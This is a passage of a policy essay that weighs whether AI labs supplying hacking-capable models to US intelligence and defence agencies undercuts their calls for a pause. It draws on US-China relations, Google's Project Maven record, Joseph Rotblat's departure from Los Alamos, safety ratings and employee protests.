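| April | Anthropic | Could not offer Mythos to about 70 more companies | Press report |
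| April | Google | Let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose | Press reports |
| May | NSA | Left "any lawful use" out of its contract with Anthropic | Anonymous officials |
| June | Anthropic | Shut down two models after an export order | Official letter and company action |
| Before 9 July | OpenAI | Limited the preview of GPT-5.6 | Hiscott and colleagues |

The labs did make gains, but both concern only Americans' privacy. OpenAI got its new clause only after a public backlash against the deal it had already signed, so the backlash may have done more to secure the clause than the company's position as a supplier. The government's gains affect which models the labs can release, when and to whom.

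The June export order is a useful test of whether supplying the government earns a lab favourable treatment. Anthropic was already supplying the NSA when the Commerce Department issued the order. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and soon faced a similar restriction. Neither company's government work earned it an exemption.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. It wanted legal obligations for all frontier developers, but President Trump's June order made testing voluntary, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic viewed the order favourably. The White House accord, also voluntary, came 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but no public evidence links the accord to the NSA work.

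A supplier can influence a particular use of its system only if it knows about that use beforehand. The Washington Post reported that Claude, as part of a military targeting system, may have played a role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", since a person had made the final decision.

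A lab may have won concessions that nobody has disclosed. It could support its claim of influence without revealing secrets by naming one limit on foreign hacking that an agency accepted at the lab's request and that a competitor's contract lacks.

### Whether Beijing could accept a pause from such a company

Suppose a Chinese negotiator reads Anthropic's proposal for a slower pace and knows that the NSA is using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The negotiator would naturally suspect that the company wants China to stop while its own customer keeps the advantage.

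*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. He described a risk to China's critical infrastructure but didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he didn't mention China's own hacking.

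Anonymous sources gave Bloomberg a fuller account in August, which appears in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. They said officials in Beijing feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. From the officials' point of view, the company supplies those who might attack China and denies China the same tool for defense. A Chinese hospital that runs Ferry, for example, can't use Mythos to check it. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said on the record that American AI companies' ability to share customers' data with their government or military was a growing security concern.

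Some Chinese observers are less hostile. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that people in China sometimes call Claude "anti-China AI", yet programmers there like it, and some technology outlets sympathised with Anthropic after its stand against the Pentagon. So a refusal that hurts a lab's own interests can impress people even in a rival country. But these programmers and journalists won't be the ones negotiating a treaty.

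China also has its own reasons to want limits. Martin reports that the day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator published a framework that lists loss of control over AI as a core risk. In August a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on their power and risks. This resembles the labs' vetted access. Beijing could support such rules even if it believed nothing Anthropic says.

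The standard reply to the suspicion is that strength makes rivals willing to negotiate. A trailing country may accept a limit because it would also bind the leading country, which fits Medeiros's account of China's interest in talks. The argument works only if the leading country is willing to stop. In August a White House spokeswoman said the administration was "doubling down on innovation to widen the gap" with the rest of the world. Chinese negotiators will give that statement more weight than a company's essay calling for restraint.

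States that hack each other can still make agreements. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had already shown that the NSA had broken into Huawei, and the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. The security company FireEye later found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, though the decline began before the deal. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage and followed a threat of sanctions, so it offers little support for the idea that better hacking tools produce agreements.

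The United States and China distrust each other. *China-linked hackers behind AI-powered breaches at US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story from December, says American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into networks at several US agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. Beijing denies such accusations. Any pause would therefore need checks that don't depend on either side's word.

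Inspectors who verify a pause would need to see inside Chinese data centres, and Beijing would worry that they were also mapping targets. A company that supplies the NSA, and whose engineers reportedly work there, is a poor choice to provide the inspectors or their software. It could still propose the pause if a neutral body carried out the inspections.

The proposals also lack detail. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's specifies what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Settling those terms in public would help more than another warning, because China could then judge them without having to judge the company.

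### Google's departure from Project Maven and its return

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside the company saw it as a way into larger defence work. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and at least a dozen resigned. In 2018 Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It also withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing both those principles and its lack of some required government certifications, so it may have given up less than the size of the contract suggests.

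In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because of its refusal. But the refusal didn't stop the project. Palantir took up the work (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*), and the targeting system that reportedly used Claude in Iran carries the Maven name.

Google returned to military work in stages. It won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, citing a "complex geopolitical landscape", and by May 2026 it had agreed to put Gemini on classified networks. It still turns down some work. Bloomberg News reported that Google left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review.

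Google's principles, which lasted about six and a half years, didn't list the changes in the world that would justify dropping them, so outsiders couldn't check whether those changes had happened. A lab that starts supplying offensive cyber capability can make the same mistake by never saying what would make it stop.

### Joseph Rotblat and the condition for stopping

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He thought that only the threat of retaliation could keep Hitler from using it. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say over dinner that the project's main purpose was to subdue the Russians. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave,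 and did so that Christmas.

Rotblat's reason for taking part was conditional, and he left when the condition no longer held. Most of his colleagues had given similar reasons but stayed. According to him, some stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they wanted to end the war with Japan, and some because they worried about their careers.

Anthropic says it supplies democracies because autocracies might otherwise dominate. An assessor should ask what would make that reason no longer apply. Nazi Germany's bomb project ended, but if China always stays a few months behind, its progress could justify supplying the NSA indefinitely. Groves's remark suggests also checking whether the stated purpose has changed from matching a rival to keeping permanent superiority.

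No lab is publicly known to have said what would end its supply of hacking models to an agency. Anthropic's list of criteria for government exceptions comes closest, and it includes legal authority and independent oversight. Presumably an agency that lost its oversight would no longer qualify, but the list doesn't cover who would detect the loss. A usable condition would be more specific. For example, a lab could promise to withdraw its engineers if the agency refused an outside inspection of its logs, if a court found that it had used the model illegally, or if the United States and China agreed to verified limits on such models.

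Leaving isn't always the most useful choice. Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima eight months later. Protest from inside didn't help much at the time either. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender, but it never reached President Truman. Scientists who left and scientists who stayed both gained influence later. Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Hans Bethe, who stayed at Los Alamos until the war ended, advised President Eisenhower and supported a ban on nuclear tests. Bethe's work on the bomb didn't disqualify him as an advocate of restraint, but the limits he supported also applied to his own country's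 programme.

### What safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, added an indicator for military use to the July 2026 edition of its index. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, press reports and a company survey. The military indicator covers what a company supplies and how its policies and safeguards govern the work. Its definition lists targeting, surveillance, autonomous weapons and battlefield decision support as examples, but not hacking, although the entry on Anthropic mentions that the NSA was using Mythos.

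The military-use indicator can hardly affect the ranking. It is one of nine in its domain, and the overall grade is the average of six domains. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, it would count for just under 2 percent of the total (1/54). Cutting a company's mark on it from an A (4.0) to an F (0) would lower the overall score by 0.07. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, so Anthropic would still have come first even with that cut. The reviewers could choose their own weights, so the effect may have been larger.

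They did criticise Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" and recommended stronger safeguards for military use. But they explicitly discussed military work only for Anthropic, so its record may look worse by comparison than it is. The evidence also only ran to 3 June, just before the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had engineers inside the NSA. Ranking Anthropic first doesn't necessarily contradict its reported link to the strike on the Minab school, because the index mostly measures other things and Anthropic's grade was only a C+. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, does see a contradiction.

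The institute isn't neutral on these questions. Its president, Max Tegmark, rejects the strategy of a democratic lead, and the institute has long campaigned against autonomous weapons. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and averaged their grades. A more basic weakness is that it can't verify what companies tell it.

Outside reviews of security have a similar problem. In December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. RAND thought the newspaper was referring to RAND's August research, and Anthropic replied that RAND had worked without access to its systems. If the models are vulnerable, vetting users protects less than the labs suggest, because hackers who steal a model can use it without the lab's approval.

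### Staff letters, resignations and polls

Employee protests are also credible signals, because employees know more than outside reviewers and can lose their jobs for dissenting. In April 2026, around 600 Google employees, many at DeepMind, asked their chief executive not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. Google signed a deal for classified work anyway, and at least one DeepMind researcher resigned over it. Researchers at OpenAI and Google had also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that this brief added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google, so staff can affect a customer's view of a company even when they don't change its policy.

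The 600 signatures, compared with thousands in 2018, may mean that fewer employees now object or that more are afraid to sign. In 2024 Google dismissed more than 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A petition also doesn't count employees who support the work or have no opinion.

There is no known public letter from Anthropic's staff about the NSA, and their silence is particularly hard to interpret. They may approve, they may not know the details, or those who do may not be allowed to talk because of their security clearances. Some may also be waiting until they can sell their shares.

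Resignations can be ambiguous even when people explain them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name a contract. Lazzaro found departures from OpenAI in 2024 similarly hard to interpret, because most of those leaving gave only standard explanations. A resignation is good evidence about military work only if the person names that work as the reason, as Kalinowski did.

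Polls reach people with no stake in the companies, but their questions tend to be broad. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59 percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The survey predates Mythos, and the question did not mention spying or any particular lab, so the result can't show whether supplying the NSA reduces trust in Anthropic.

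A simple experiment could test whether supplying offensive cyber capability makes a lab's calls for restraint less credible. Researchers could show a random half of a sample Anthropic's call for a slower pace, and show the other half the same text with an added sentence saying that the company supplies hacking models to the NSA. The effect would be the difference in the share of each group that finds the call credible. Repeating the experiment in the United States, Germany and Brazil would show whether reactions differ by country.
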